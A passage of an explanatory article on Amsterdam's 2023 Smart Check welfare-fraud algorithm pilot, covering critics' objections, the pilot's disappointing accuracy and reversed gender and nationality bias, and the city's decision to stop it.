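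Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said, "We distrusted it from the start." She and other advocates would rather the city had dealt with the rising cost of living and the constant demands for paperwork. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

The officials had asked how to distribute wrongful investigations, and the council members questioned whether the city should run the system at all. None of these objections was about which fairness measure to use, and choosing the best model on a frontier does not answer them. The city went ahead, and elected councillors learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start.

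### The pilot and the decision to stop

Before the pilot, internal tests suggested that the corrected model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. The city also stated in the Dutch government's algorithm register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost every sensitive characteristic.

The pilot ran from June to August 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. Smart Check led to more investigations instead of fewer, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding the right cases. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were wrongly flagged more often than non-Dutch ones.

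More than half of the training cases had been worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so a model trained on those cases would tend to flag too many. Lighthouse Reports thought the city could have fixed that by raising the score at which it flagged an application. The reversed bias is harder to explain, though chance may account for part of it. For example, if 800 women and 800 men had applied and the model had wrongly flagged 15% of the men, chance would produce a difference of at least 22% in about one pilot in 13. The two accounts also disagree about whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications during the pilot, which affects how far anyone can compare caseworkers with the model.

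The project manager, Paul de Koning, wanted to test for about another year, but accepted that the city could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later told the council that he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

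Groot Wassink did not have to choose between accuracy and fairness, because the model had fallen short on both. If it had found many more errors but stayed biased against women, he would have needed a rule for how much accuracy to trade for fairness, or a limit on acceptable bias, and the city had published neither. A lender's executive who rejects a less discriminatory alternative (LDA) faces the same question but does not have to answer it before an elected council.

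By stopping the pilot, the city also chose to rely on its caseworkers, whose decisions it had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, told the Pulitzer Center reporters that this was "a bit like no decision", although the old process had biases of its own. The city has promised a report on those biases but has postponed it several times.
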